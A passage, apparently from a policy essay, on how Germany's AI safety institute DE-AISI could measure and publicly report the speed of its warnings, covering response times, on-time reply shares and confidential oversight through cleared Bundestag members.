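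The best measure of a hub is probably the time from finding to response. For each warning, the institute could record when it made the finding, when it sent the warning, when each recipient replied and when somebody fixed the problem. These dates would show whether the delay came from the testers, the delivery of the warning or the recipient. Germany could start the record now, while DE-AISI is small, and compare the times with how long the BSI took to reach the same recipients before the institute existed.

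The average reply time leaves out warnings that were never answered. If recipients answer eight of ten warnings in five days and never answer the other two, the average is still five days. The institute should therefore also publish the share of warnings answered on time, which in this case is 80%.

Confidentiality makes all of this harder for outsiders to check. The public can't distinguish a secret repair that saved the payment system from a secret warning that a minister ignored, because it sees neither. An institute can therefore look much better than it is if it talks only about its successes, or look idle if it does its best work in secret.

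Wählisch suggests publishing aggregated figures, anonymised cases and accounts of policy changes. SB 53 similarly requires California's emergency office to produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Attackers would learn nothing useful from reading, for example, that DE-AISI sent 12 urgent warnings in a year and received nine replies on time. The full record could go to a few members of the Bundestag with access to classified material, who could ask about the three warnings that were not answered on time.
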